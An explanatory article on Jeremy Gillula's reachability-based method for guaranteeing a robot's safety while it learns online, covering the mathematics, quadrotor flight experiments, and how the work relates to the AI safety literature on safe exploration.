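# Jeremy Gillula's guaranteed-safe online learning and the AI safety literature on safe exploration

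## What problem was Jeremy Gillula trying to solve?

Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability (GSOLR) is a method for letting a robot learn by trial and error without wrecking itself. Jeremy Gillula developed it in the early 2010s, as a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, with his adviser, the control theorist Claire Tomlin. The method uses two controllers, which are rules that turn sensor readings into motor commands. One controller learns "online", meaning while the robot is operating rather than beforehand on stored data. Engineers compute the other from a model of the robot's physics, and it takes over at the last point where it can still rule out a crash.

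### Learning on a machine that can break

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Suppose a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, has to hold a given height. The designer writes a reward that grows as the height error shrinks. The learning algorithm flies the quadrotor with an initial control rule, records the rewards, adjusts the rule and flies again. If this succeeds, the quadrotor learns to hold its height without anyone working out the right rule by hand.

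A learning algorithm can find out whether an unfamiliar command works better than the current one only by trying it, which researchers call exploration. Exploration does little harm in a video game, because a lost game restarts. But a quadrotor may not fly again if its controller tries cutting the motors, and then the learning stops too. Adding a penalty for crashes does not solve this problem, because the quadrotor has to crash before the algorithm can learn from the penalty.

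Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, gave this danger as the reason roboticists had seldom used reinforcement learning on physical machines. They pointed in particular to spurious training data. A sensor glitch or freak gust during one flight can push the control rule in the wrong direction, and the next flight then uses the worse rule. Starting from a controller that already flies well therefore doesn't remove the risk.

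*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), a later paper that Gillula co-wrote, describes several ways engineers had reduced the risk while a robot was learning. A trained pilot stood ready to take over a learning helicopter by remote control, a car practised power slides on an empty test track, and a quadrotor performed aerobatics inside a safety net. These precautions mostly worked, but each suited only its own demonstration. There is no obvious equivalent of the net, for example, for a drone flying above a street. Handing control to a human pilot is also a notorious source of accidents.

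The other natural answer is to let the robot crash in simulation and then move the finished controller to the real machine. Roboticists often do this. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, say simulation is often the safer and more efficient way to develop a drone's controller, but that small differences between simulator and reality can make the controller work less well on the actual drone. Fisac and colleagues had earlier made a stronger version of the point, citing evidence that small changes between training and testing conditions can disrupt neural-network controllers. Simulation shortens the dangerous period on the real machine but doesn't eliminate it, and a guarantee has to cover what remains.

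### States, disturbances and the safe set

To guarantee anything about a robot, an engineer first needs to describe its situation precisely. The list of numbers that describes a system at one moment is called its state, and the length of that list is its dimension. For a quadrotor moving only up and down, the state is two numbers, altitude and vertical speed, so the problem is two-dimensional even though the quadrotor is a three-dimensional object. A quadrotor that can also travel sideways, tilt and spin usually needs twelve numbers. The computations behind GSOLR require much more computing power as the dimension increases.

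The designer then declares some states unacceptable, and these form the failure set. The failure set for a quadrotor flying indoors might contain every state in which the quadrotor touches the floor or the ceiling.

Gillula's approach also uses a model that predicts how the state changes when the motors receive a given command. No model is exact, because rotors differ slightly between vehicles, air behaves differently near the ground, and an open window can let in a draft. The approach groups everything the model leaves out into a single term, the disturbance, and assumes a limit on its size, called the disturbance bound. The designer doesn't have to predict the disturbance at any moment, but must be right that it stays within the bound.

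The safe set is the set of states from which some control strategy avoids the failure set under any disturbance within the bound. This holds even if every gust arrives at the worst moment and from the worst direction, as if an opponent were choosing them. Reachability analysis computes the states from which a system can be kept out of the failure set, or driven into it, under a given model.

A state can be outside both the safe set and the failure set. A car heading at 100 km/h toward a wall ten metres away has not hit anything yet, but no driver can prevent the crash.

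### A falling quadrotor

In a hypothetical example, a quadrotor is 1.2 m above the floor and falling at 3 m/s. At full thrust, its rotors can slow the fall at 4 m/s² after accounting for gravity. The designer assumes that a disturbance, such as a downdraught, could reduce this by up to 1 m/s², so in the worst case the quadrotor brakes at 3 m/s².

The stopping distance of an object that brakes steadily is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. Here that is 9/(2 × 3) = 1.5 m, and the quadrotor has only 1.2 m. The state is already unsafe, even though the quadrotor would take about another half second to reach the floor if it braked as hard as it could against the worst disturbance. The backup controller (the rule that takes over at the edge of the safe set) would have had to step in earlier to guarantee that the quadrotor stopped in time. At 1.2 m, it can stop a fall of at most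 about 2.7 m/s.

If the designer is more optimistic and assumes a disturbance bound of 0.2 m/s², worst-case braking rises to 3.8 m/s². The stopping distance drops to 9/(2 × 3.8), or about 1.18 m, which leaves 2 cm to spare. The same vehicle at the same height and speed now counts as safe, and the learning controller keeps operating it.

Suppose this smaller bound is wrong and the true disturbance is 1 m/s². Even if full thrust begins at once, the quadrotor hits the floor at the square root of 9 − (2 × 3 × 1.2), or about 1.3 m/s. In practice it would probably hit harder, since the backup controller would not act until the vehicle reached the edge of a safe set that is too large. Every guarantee of this type depends on an assumption about the disturbance, and here that assumption was wrong even though the arithmetic was correct.

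A cautious designer might respond by choosing a very large bound. That has a price as well, as the same illustrative vehicle shows:

| Disturbance bound (m/s²) | Worst-case braking (m/s²) | Distance to stop from 3 m/s (m) | Fastest safe fall at 1.2 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.18 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.50 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.50 | 1.55 |

With a disturbance bound of 3 m/s², the backup controller interrupts any fall faster than about 1.5 m/s at this height, so the learning controller hardly gets to practise quick descents, even if the task requires them. With a bound above 4 m/s², the assumed disturbance overpowers the rotors, so no state counts as safe and the guarantee rules out flying at all. A guarantee's conservativeness is how much truly safe behaviour it forbids because its assumptions are too pessimistic.

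Gillula needed a safeguard that would hold however badly the learning went, but that still left the learning algorithm enough freedom to learn. Fixing a bound on the disturbance in advance forces a trade-off between these aims, because the designer has to guess the disturbance before the robot has flown. Gillula and Tomlin wanted safety that was "neither too liberal nor too conservative", so they proposed learning the bound from flight data and recomputing the safe set as the data came in. They called this iterated version IGSOLR and tried it on a real quadrotor learning to control its altitude.

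The robot needs a good bound to fly safely, but it has to fly to get one. Fisac and colleagues later treated this circularity as central to the approach, writing that "the relation between safety and learning is reciprocal". Whether the circularity is harmless depends on how the method makes the robot behave while its bound is still poor.

### From desert vehicles to privacy

Gillula had worked on autonomous machines well before his doctorate. Team Caltech's *Technical Paper* (2003) lists him among the students converting a 1996 Chevrolet Tahoe into a driverless vehicle for the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race run by the US military's research agency. For the 2005 race the team entered a vehicle called Alice, which had to cover about 130 miles of difficult terrain in under ten hours. In the acknowledgements of a Caltech thesis, Cremean credits Gillula with leading Alice's sensor fusion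 and mapping, which combined readings from several sensors into one map of the ground ahead. Alice did not win, but in *How to teach a van to drive*, Gillula and Leibs considered the project a success as a way of training engineers.

He took his bachelor's degree at Caltech in 2006 and completed his doctorate at Stanford in 2013, working with Tomlin, who had moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005. His thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (Gillula, 2013), collects the work on GSOLR and its extensions. In the abstract, he claims only that the outer controller "seeks to guarantee" safety against worst-case disturbances. He also expresses the hope that high-performance learning systems might one day be usable where failures are dangerous.

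*My Own Devices*, Gelfand's profile for Caltech's alumni, reports that halfway through the doctorate Gillula realised he was being kept awake by what companies were doing with their users' data, rather than by the question "will my robot crash and burn?" After eight months as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, he became a staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group in San Francisco. He later directed its technology projects, which according to InfoconDB's *Jeremy Gillula* included Privacy Badger, a browser extension, and Certbot, which helps website operators set up encrypted connections.

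He stayed for six years and then moved to Google as a staff privacy engineer. Gelfand's profile, the source for the Google job, is undated. It probably dates from about May 2022, because it appears in Caltech Alumni's *Collections* beside an article on the first image of the Milky Way's central black hole, which astronomers released that month. He may have changed jobs since.

The research continued without him at its centre. He co-authored *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) and the 2017 framework paper, which lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation as his address. Control researchers still cite the framework, as Liu, Cho and Choi did in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* in November 2026.

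### A proof about behaviour during learning

Gillula worked on the problem that AI safety researchers call safe exploration: how to try unfamiliar actions in order to learn, without causing irreversible or unacceptable harm. His work interests them mainly because it offers a guarantee of safety.

Most methods for making a learning system safer penalise bad outcomes or weight them more heavily, so that the system produces fewer of them as training proceeds, but they don't guarantee safety. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a 2005 method by Geibel and Wysotzki, which weighed the expected reward against the risk of ending in an error state. It allowed quite general learning strategies but provided no guarantee. Some methods before Gillula's did provide guarantees. In 2003 Perkins and Barto had a learning system switch among controllers that engineers had designed beforehand to be safe.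 This approach had solid theory behind it but tightly restricted what the system could do.

GSOLR aims for a proof without that restriction. If the model and the disturbance bound are right, and the robot starts inside the safe set, it stays out of the failure set throughout training, even at the start, when the learning controller may know nothing. The proof makes no assumption about the learning algorithm, which is especially attractive for neural networks because engineers find it hard to predict reliably what a half-trained network will do. Engineers do need a model of the physics, a defensible bound on its errors, and a failure set defined as a region of the state space. All three are feasible for the task of keeping a quadrotor from hitting the floor.

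## How does the method keep a robot safe while it learns?

Most of the computation in GSOLR happens before the robot moves. An engineer computes the safe set and backup controller from a model and stores both in a table, so in flight the robot's computer only has to look up its current state. Fisac and colleagues later gave the most complete account of the mathematics.

### A game against the disturbance

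The model is an equation for how the state changes:

x′ = f(x, u, d)

Here x is the state, x′ is its rate of change, u is the command to the motors and d is the disturbance. The function f comes from the robot's physics. For a quadrotor that only moves up and down, altitude changes at the vertical speed, and Fisac and colleagues modelled the vertical acceleration as

acceleration = k₁u + k₀ − 9.8 + d

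The command u runs from 0 (no thrust) to 1 (full thrust), and the 9.8 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. To find the constants k₁ and k₀, the researchers put the quadrotor on a scale and measured how much less it pressed down at different thrust commands. The term d represents any other force on the vehicle.

The analysis then treats the problem as a game between two players. One chooses the control u to keep the robot out of the failure set, and the other chooses the disturbance d to drive it in. The second player has a slight advantage because d can depend on the current u, but not on later ones.

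The engineer scores the game with a function l(x) that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it, usually the distance to the failure set. The score for a whole flight is the lowest value l reaches, since a single collision loses the game. The safety value function V(x) is the score when the game starts from state x and both sides play as well as they can. If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can avoid failure forever, so x belongs to the safe set.

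Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, introduces the idea with a car approaching a yellow light. Depending on its speed and distance, it may already be too late to avoid a traffic violation. Suppose, to simplify his example, that the car has to stop before a line, and that l is its distance from the line. Its brakes can slow it at 6 m/s², but the designer assumes a wet road could take away up to 1 m/s², which leaves 5 m/s² in the worst case. At 15 m/s it then needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop. If it is 30 m from the line, V is 7.5 m, the distance it would have left after stopping. At 20 m, V is −2.5 m and the car is certain to cross the line if the road is as bad as the designer fears. (By the same calculation, the falling quadrotor described earlier had a V of −0.3 m with a disturbance bound of 1 m/s².)

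### Working backwards from failure

Few systems have a formula for V as simple as the car's, which is distance minus speed squared over ten. In general the engineer has to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which describes the value of a game played in continuous time:

0 = min { l(x) − V(x,t),  ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of [ ∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d) ] }

V(x,T) = l(x)

The game runs until time T, and V(x,t) is its value when the state is x at time t. The term ∂V/∂x measures how V changes with each number in the state. Multiplying it by f gives the rate at which V changes because the robot is moving. "Max over u of min over d" means that the controller chooses the command u that makes this rate as high as possible under the worst disturbance d. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes only because less time is left.

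The outer "min" is zero only if one of the two expressions is zero and the other is zero or positive. The first expression, l − V, can't be negative because the worst moment of a flight is at least as bad as the present moment. When V is lower than l, the worst moment is still ahead, so the second expression must be zero. This means V stays constant while both sides play their best. For example, when the car brakes as hard as it can on the wettest road the designer allows for, its distance from the line shrinks by v metres per second, where v is its speed. Its stopping distance, v²/10, shrinks at (2v × 5)/10, which is also v. The two changes cancel, so V stays the same until the car stops.

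The second line of the equation explains why the computation runs backwards. At time T the game is over and only the present distance from failure counts, so V equals l. Everything earlier follows from that. Akametalu does this on a grid of states, starting with V = l at every grid point and then repeating one update:

new V(x) = min { l(x),  max over u of min over d of old V(x + Δt·f(x,u,d)) }

For each grid point, the computer tries the available commands against the possible disturbances and calculates where the robot would be after a short time Δt. It estimates V there from the neighbouring grid points, then keeps the lower of this value and l at the original grid point. The first pass finds states one time step away from a failure that no command can prevent, and the second finds those two steps away. Once further passes stop changing V, it no longer depends on how much time is left,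 and the safe set holds indefinitely.

### The switching rule

Once the engineer has V, the rule for running the robot is short:

- If V(x) > 0, send the learning controller's command to the motors.
- Otherwise, send the backup controller's command, which is the u that achieves the "max over u of min over d" in the equation.

At 15 m/s, the driver could do anything until the car was 22.5 m from the line, and would then have to brake fully. Control engineers call a rule like this "least restrictive" because it overrides the learner only at the edge of the safe set.

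The safety proof relies on physical motion being continuous. A robot cannot leave the safe set without passing through its edge, where V is zero. At the edge, the backup command keeps V from falling under any disturbance within the bound, so the robot never leaves. The proof doesn't depend on the learning controller's commands, so it holds for any learning algorithm, including one that is badly designed, has learned from corrupted data, or outputs random numbers.

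The method needs the robot to start inside the safe set and to have accurate readings of its whole state. Fisac and colleagues got these readings from a motion-capture system, in which cameras around the room track the vehicle. The backup command also has to take effect right at the edge of the safe set. Since a digital controller reads the state only at intervals, a real system probably needs a small margin.

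Fisac and colleagues' backup controller uses the command that raises V fastest, because the model may be wrong and a strong push inward leaves more room for error. In theory, a gentler controller would also work. At the edge, any command that stops V from falling is enough, so the robot could use whichever of these is closest to the learner's command.

### Keeping a vehicle in view

Gillula and Tomlin began in 2011 with a paper on learning about a bounded system, one whose behaviour is unknown but stays within known limits. The next year they presented GSOLR with the example of a quadrotor tracking a ground vehicle. According to Gillula's thesis, the quadrotor had to keep the vehicle in its field of view at all times while building a model of the vehicle's motion. He also used a simpler example, a simulated inverted pendulum, which is a pole that falls over unless a controller balances it.

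The tracking task uses a broader idea of disturbance than the altitude example does. Failure meant losing sight of the vehicle, and the disturbance that could cause it was the vehicle's own unknown movement. The quadrotor didn't need to predict where the vehicle would turn next, as long as the vehicle's motion stayed within the assumed limits.

*A Literature Review of Learning and Optimization Methods Applied to Quadrotor Control* (Xiao, 2016) reports that hovering higher was safer but gave the quadrotor less information about how it moved. Gillula and Tomlin compared GSOLR with one controller that pursued only safety and another that pursued only learning. GSOLR kept the safety guarantee of the first while learning the vehicle's dynamics. Because safety and learning conflict in this task, it tests the method better than avoiding a floor, which a controller could do by staying far from the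 floor without giving up anything.

### Learning the bound in flight

IGSOLR learns the disturbance bound from flight data and also lets it vary with the state. The air pushes on a quadrotor differently just above the floor, for example, so a single bound for the whole room would have to be large enough for the place where the disturbance is greatest. Gillula and Tomlin allowed the bound to be either parametric (a fixed formula with a few adjustable numbers) or nonparametric (a curve whose shape comes from the data).

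In Gillula and Tomlin's altitude test, the quadrotor stayed safe while it learned a controller that outperformed the one they had tuned by hand. As far as they knew, no one in robotics had previously learned worst-case disturbances online to guarantee safety.

But a bound learned from data is less reliable than one known to be true, because the robot has measured disturbances only where it has flown. If those places were calmer than the rest, the estimated bound will be too small and the new safe set too large, and the switching rule will let the learner fly into the part of the set that isn't safe.

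### When the bound is wrong

Akametalu, Gillula and colleagues continued this work in 2014. They estimated the disturbance with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a whole function from measurements at a few points. It also gives a margin of error, which widens with distance from the measurements. Xiao reports that learning improved compared with the original GSOLR.

Even with a margin of error, the true disturbance can exceed the bound. The backup controller then takes over too late, as in the example of the falling quadrotor, and the robot may crash.

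Such a crash wouldn't contradict the proof, which only covers disturbances within the bound. But the original method can't react when the bound is false, because it computes V from that bound. V therefore stays positive in states from which the quadrotor is no longer guaranteed to be able to stop, and the learner keeps control. The backup controller also uses the wrong V to choose its command, though full thrust is still the right command for a quadrotor falling toward the floor.

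The computation can still be useful if the bound is false in places. Fisac and colleagues proved that the bound only needs to be right along one contour of V, meaning all the states where V has a particular nonnegative value. If the backup controller takes over at that contour, the robot can't cross it, so it doesn't matter how wrong the model is on the other side.

Suppose the last 5 m before the car's stop line are covered in ice that the designer didn't know about. Under the ordinary rule, a car at 15 m/s starts braking 22.5 m from the line, where V is zero. It reaches the ice at about 7 m/s and slides over the line. If it had started braking at 27.5 m, where V is 5 m, it would have stopped just short of the ice. The designer's assumption about the brakes was false only on the ice, so it would have held for the whole stop. But a robot doesn't know in advance which contour it can trust.

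### Combining worst cases with probabilities

The 2017 framework deals with this by estimating how likely the bound is to be right. Each time the robot moves, its computer subtracts the acceleration the model predicted from the acceleration it measured to get a measurement of d. A Gaussian process uses these measurements to give a mean and a standard deviation for the disturbance at every state. Fisac and colleagues set the bound at each state in their experiments to the range that should contain the disturbance with 95% probability, which is within about two standard deviations of the mean. The game is then a worst-case analysis within that range, and the probability applies to whether the range contains the disturbance.

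The 95% applies to each state separately, so it doesn't mean that a flight has a 95% chance of being safe. If 20 states were independent, the chance that the bound was right at all of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The real chance is higher because neighbouring states tend to have similar disturbances.

For a guarantee about the whole flight, the computer would estimate the probability that the bound holds everywhere on at least one contour between the robot and the failure set. The backup controller would take over whenever this probability dropped below a chosen threshold. Unfortunately the calculation is slow, and the numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could only handle about 25 sample points at a time. They therefore offered a cheaper online check, which looks only at the robot's current state:

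- If V(x) > 0 and the probability that the bound is right at x exceeds the threshold, use the learning controller.
- Otherwise, use the backup controller.

This probability starts at 95% after each recomputation and changes as measurements come in. If the measurements move the estimated mean by one standard deviation but leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability falls to about 83%, and a shift of two standard deviations lowers it to about 48%. A high threshold causes frequent interruptions, while a low one raises the risk that the disturbance exceeds its bound before the backup controller acts.

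The check that needs less computation gives a much weaker guarantee. When the backup controller takes over at the threshold, V will hold steady or rise at that moment with at least the threshold probability, but this doesn't ensure that the robot stays safe afterwards. Fisac and colleagues describe this check as a useful heuristic, and they used it in their flight tests.

### Three flights

In the first of their three quadrotor experiments, the quadrotor had to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The researchers used a fixed disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s² in either direction, with the original switching rule and no online check. The learning controller started with every weight set to zero, so its first action was to switch off the thrust in mid-air. The quadrotor fell until it reached the edge of the safe set, where the backup controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above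 the floor.

The quadrotor hovered there for a while as control switched rapidly between the two controllers. This "chattering" slowed the learning, because the algorithm could learn little about its own commands while the backup controller was overriding them. After about 40 seconds the learner climbed away, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target heights. The backup controller still stepped in during fast descents. The quadrotor never crashed, even though its learning controller had begun by dropping it.

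The second experiment tested the method while the learned bound was still poor. The quadrotor began with the same cautious bound and a hand-tuned controller. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer estimated a new bound and spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set, which was too large. Soon afterwards, the quadrotor measured disturbances close to the limit of the new bound. Confidence in the model fell, and the backup controller repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the ground. Another estimate, from the first 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size, and the check didn't have to intervene again. Learning the bound in flight therefore went wrong at first, as the circularity of the approach would suggest, but the online check kept the quadrotor safe until more data corrected the error.

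For the last experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched to a lighter quadrotor and assumed a bound of 2 m/s² in either direction, which was ample for ordinary flight. About 45 seconds in, they turned on a fan on the ground, angled slightly upward, so the airflow was strongest near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check. When the check was on, the backup controller took over as soon as measurements near the floor did not match the model, and the quadrotor avoided that area for the rest of the flight.

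The fan is a demanding test because the theory treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, and turning on a fan changes that function mid-flight. The check still worked, probably because the airflow grew stronger gradually toward the floor, which gave the quadrotor some warning while it still had room to climb. A disturbance that appeared suddenly at full strength near the edge of the safe set would give no such warning. The experiment also compares only two flights, so it shows that the check can prevent a crash but not how reliably.

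## Did AI safety researchers use this work?

Gillula had already moved into privacy work when AI safety researchers described their own version of his problem. In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that may come from poor design. Safe exploration was one of its five problems, and one example was a robot helicopter crashing into the ground.

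"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., version dated 25 July 2016) lists 170 references, and none is by Gillula. It is connected to his work indirectly, through citations of two earlier papers that Tomlin co-wrote, a paper that mentions Gillula's work to disagree with it, and a survey that includes one of his papers.

### A dive the robot can pull out of

Engineers already programmed fixed responses to known dangers. For example, a robot helicopter could be made to override its learning algorithm and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them, but a system running a power grid could fail in too many ways for anyone to list. Even for the helicopter, they expected a more principled method to save engineering effort.

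GSOLR is a more principled version of this override, since it computes how close is too close at each speed. But it doesn't protect against failures that the designer didn't think to declare.

Two of the agenda's six research directions are even closer to GSOLR. Under "bounded exploration", an agent runs freely inside a region where it can recover from even its worst action, or where the harm is limited. The example is a quadcopter flying high enough for a human or another controller to rescue it. Amodei and colleagues added that a model could be used to predict whether an action would take the agent outside the region. "Trusted policy oversight" allows only actions from which a trusted controller is expected to be able to recover. A quadcopter may dive toward the ground if that controller can pull out in time, and the falling-quadrotor example uses the same calculation.

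The safe set and the backup controller are both recognisable here, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Researchers had been using helicopters to study reinforcement learning for years, and flying instructors know to take the controls while recovery is still possible. Amodei and colleagues also related bounded exploration to other work in control theory, including H-infinity control, which designs controllers to limit the effect of the worst disturbance, and a 2012 paper on "regional verification" by Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake. Steinhardt, who also co-wrote the agenda, had therefore worked on verifying uncertain physical systems and probably didn't need Gillula's papers to think of the idea.

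### Reachability under another heading

Reachability analysis does appear in the agenda, but in the part on distributional change, the problem of a system meeting conditions unlike those it trained on. Amodei and colleagues thought it could provide a cautious policy for a system unsure of its situation. It could also act as a contract that lets the system improve its performance as long as a known conservative policy can always reach a safe region.

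For both uses they cited a 1999 paper by Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry on controllers for reachability specifications, and a 2005 paper by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin on Hamilton-Jacobi equations for games in continuous time. GSOLR applies the same mathematics to a learning robot. Some of the resemblance between the agenda and Gillula's method therefore comes from this shared source, not from one influencing the other.

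Amodei and colleagues added that, to their knowledge, nobody had combined this work with methods for detecting when a model fails in unfamiliar conditions. Two years earlier, in 2014, Akametalu, Gillula and colleagues had published something close to that, a method that checked its disturbance model against measurements in flight. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) describes a reachability scheme that validates its model online in this way.

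The 2014 check is much narrower than what the agenda called for. It looks for an unexpected force on a vehicle, while the agenda also covered speech recognisers that make confident mistakes with unfamiliar accents. Still, the check was a working example of a combination the agenda described as apparently untried, so the 2014 paper would have been an obvious one to cite.

### Does safety belong to states or to policies?

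The most important link for the theory is *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). The agenda cites it under bounded exploration, and it cites Gillula and Tomlin's 2011 paper on bounded systems. Moldovan and Abbeel worked at Berkeley, as Tomlin did, but they disagreed with how she and Gillula defined safety.

A Markov decision process is a model in which a system moves between states with probabilities that depend on its actions. Most exploration algorithms for such systems assume that any mistake can eventually be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel pointed out that this is false for a helicopter, which can't recover on its own after a crash. They called an exploration policy (a rule for choosing actions) safe if the robot could still get home whenever its operator recalled it:

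there is a return policy πr such that E[ Pr(πr reaches s₀ from s_T) ] ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state, s_T is the state at the moment of recall, and δ is the probability of return the operator requires. The average E covers both the robot's uncertainty about its environment and the chance events before recall. With δ = 0.99, a helicopter needs a 99% chance of landing safely when the operator ends the experiment.

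Gillula and Tomlin had defined safety by regions of the state space, which Moldovan and Abbeel considered "not always appropriate in the context of MDPs". Their counterexample is a small system that starts in state S. One policy takes the actions a, a, b, a, b and so on, and is safe at a level of 0.8. Another takes a once and then c forever, and is certain to end up in E, a state it can never leave. Both policies take action a in S and pass through state B, so forbidding these would rule out the acceptable policy as well as the disastrous one, and allowing them would rule out neither. Moldovan and Abbeel concluded that safety is a property of policies, because it depends on how often a system visits a state as well as on which states it visits.

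Suppose a drone has a 5% chance of crashing each time it flies through a certain doorway, and its owner will accept a 10% chance of losing it. Two passes carry a total risk of 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%, which is acceptable, but a third raises the risk to about 14.3%. Whether the doorway is safe to fly through therefore depends on how many times the drone has already done so.

This objection is much weaker against GSOLR, which does not allow each state some risk. If a gust within the assumed bound could cause the crash in the doorway, and no command could prevent it, the doorway is outside the safe set and the backup controller stops the drone before its first pass. If no such gust exists, the drone can go through a thousand times without accumulating risk, because each pass carries none under the model.

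The drawback is that the drone never makes the two passes its owner would have accepted. A worst-case method can't take a small risk to do something useful, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's definition allows it.

Their objection also applies if the disturbance bound is only probably right. Suppose each second of flight carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a gust stronger than the bound. The chance of at least one such gust in an hour is then about 30%. It might not cause a crash, but the guarantee no longer covers the whole flight, and longer flights are less safe even if they stay within the same set of states.

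The 2017 framework partly avoids this by treating the disturbance as a fixed function of the state. On that assumption, the robot meets the same wind whenever it returns to a state, so its earlier measurements there still hold. Risk then builds up mainly as the robot enters new parts of the state space. Real wind is somewhere between this case and one where each visit brings a new gust.

A designer could also keep the idea of a safe region by including the risk already taken as another number in the state. The doorway would then be safe for a drone that had used it once but not for one that had used it twice. But this adds a dimension to an already demanding computation. The choice between states and policies therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

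Moldovan and Abbeel gave two more counterexamples, aimed at other definitions of safety, and GSOLR handles both well. In one, the robot is certain to have a way home, but it could be either of two routes, so no single return policy works in both possible worlds. GSOLR's backup controller is a single rule that has to work against every disturbance within the bound. The other shows that a policy can look safe under the average of several possible models but be unsafe under the models themselves. GSOLR uses the worst disturbance instead of the average.

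Their own method was also conservative. Under their definition, deciding whether a safe policy exists is in general NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore replaced the safety condition with a stricter one that a computer could check. In one of their grid worlds, a move east was safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. The method overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two, so it made the move only when δ, the required probability of safety, was 0.6 or lower, even though the move met any requirement up to 0.8.

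Amodei and colleagues blurred this disagreement when they cited Moldovan and Abbeel's paper. They said it defined safety as staying within a region of the state space where actions are reversible. Reversibility is Moldovan and Abbeel's idea, but a region of the state space is closer to Gillula and Tomlin's definition, which Moldovan and Abbeel had rejected. The other paper Amodei and colleagues cited at this point was Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause's *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). Its algorithm explores without taking unsafe actions or getting stuck, even though it doesn't know in advance which actions are unsafe in which states, whereas GSOLR's designer declares the failure set beforehand.

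### What the surveys included

The agenda doesn't review the safe-exploration literature at length and refers readers to two surveys. One of them, by Martin Pecka and Tomas Svoboda (2014), covers robots that have to explore unknown states safely. Its 26 references include Gillula and Tomlin's 2011 paper, so a reader who looked up the survey could have found Gillula's work there.

The other survey, García and Fernández's *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), does not mention Gillula. It divides the field into methods that change what the learner optimises and methods that change how it explores. It places Moldovan and Abbeel in the first group, among methods that maximise reward subject to a constraint.

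GSOLR would have fitted into the second group, under "teacher advice". García and Fernández wrote that a teacher could be a human or a simple controller, and that it could supply actions whenever it considered them necessary. They also described a method by Geramifard and colleagues that is very similar to GSOLR's switching rule. The learner carries out its next action if a check finds it safe, and otherwise the teacher's action replaces it. They saw two drawbacks, which also apply to GSOLR: the designer has to model the forbidden states correctly, and the system's behaviour has to be at least partly known.

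García and Fernández may have left out the 2011 paper because their survey focused on the reinforcement-learning community and Gillula presented the paper at a robotics conference. That can't be the whole explanation, because they included one of Geramifard's papers from a 2011 control conference. They may have missed Gillula's paper.

### Who did cite him

Researchers in robotics and safe reinforcement learning continued to cite Gillula's work. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (2016), Pecka's group complains that researchers in general reinforcement learning had almost neglected safe exploration, and discusses the 2014 paper by Akametalu, Gillula and colleagues as one of the exceptions. The group also notes that the 2014 method applies only to control-affine systems, in which the command appears linearly in the equation of motion, as u does in the quadrotor's k₁u term.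 They didn't want that restriction for their own robot and tested candidate policies in a simulator instead.

The 2018 verification survey also discusses the work, describing what is evidently Gillula and Tomlin's target-tracking quadrotor. Brunke and colleagues included Gillula's work in their 2021 review of safe learning in robotics, where they tried to unify the language of control theory and reinforcement learning.

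More recent papers on safe exploration cite different papers from this work. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) lists the target-tracking paper and the 2017 framework. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (2024) lists the 2011 paper, and *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) lists the 2014 paper. Since they cite four different papers between them, they probably don't all just repeat one standard reference. But an entry in a reference list shows only that researchers knew of a paper, not that they built on its method.

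Gillula can fairly be called a precursor of AI safety research on safe exploration, because he worked on similar ideas earlier. He and Tomlin had tried their method on a real quadrotor by 2012, four years before Amodei and colleagues proposed something similar in general terms. He was one of several precursors, since Perkins and Barto's work dates from 2003. But nothing in Amodei and colleagues' references supports the idea that they developed their proposals from his.

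### Gillula's own views on AI

Gillula did discuss advanced AI with people interested in its long-term risks. On 26 May 2016, about four weeks before the agenda appeared, he and Peter Eckersley, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's chief computer scientist, spoke with Open Philanthropy. The grant-making organisation was looking into how to support work on AI policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016), summarise the discussion without quoting it and attribute only a few points to Gillula by name.

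He expected AI to progress gradually, through a continual series of software releases rather than one obvious breakthrough. Important technical developments would probably have a lead time of one to two years, even if significant moments were hard to detect. He still thought people should consider extreme scenarios and prepare for them.

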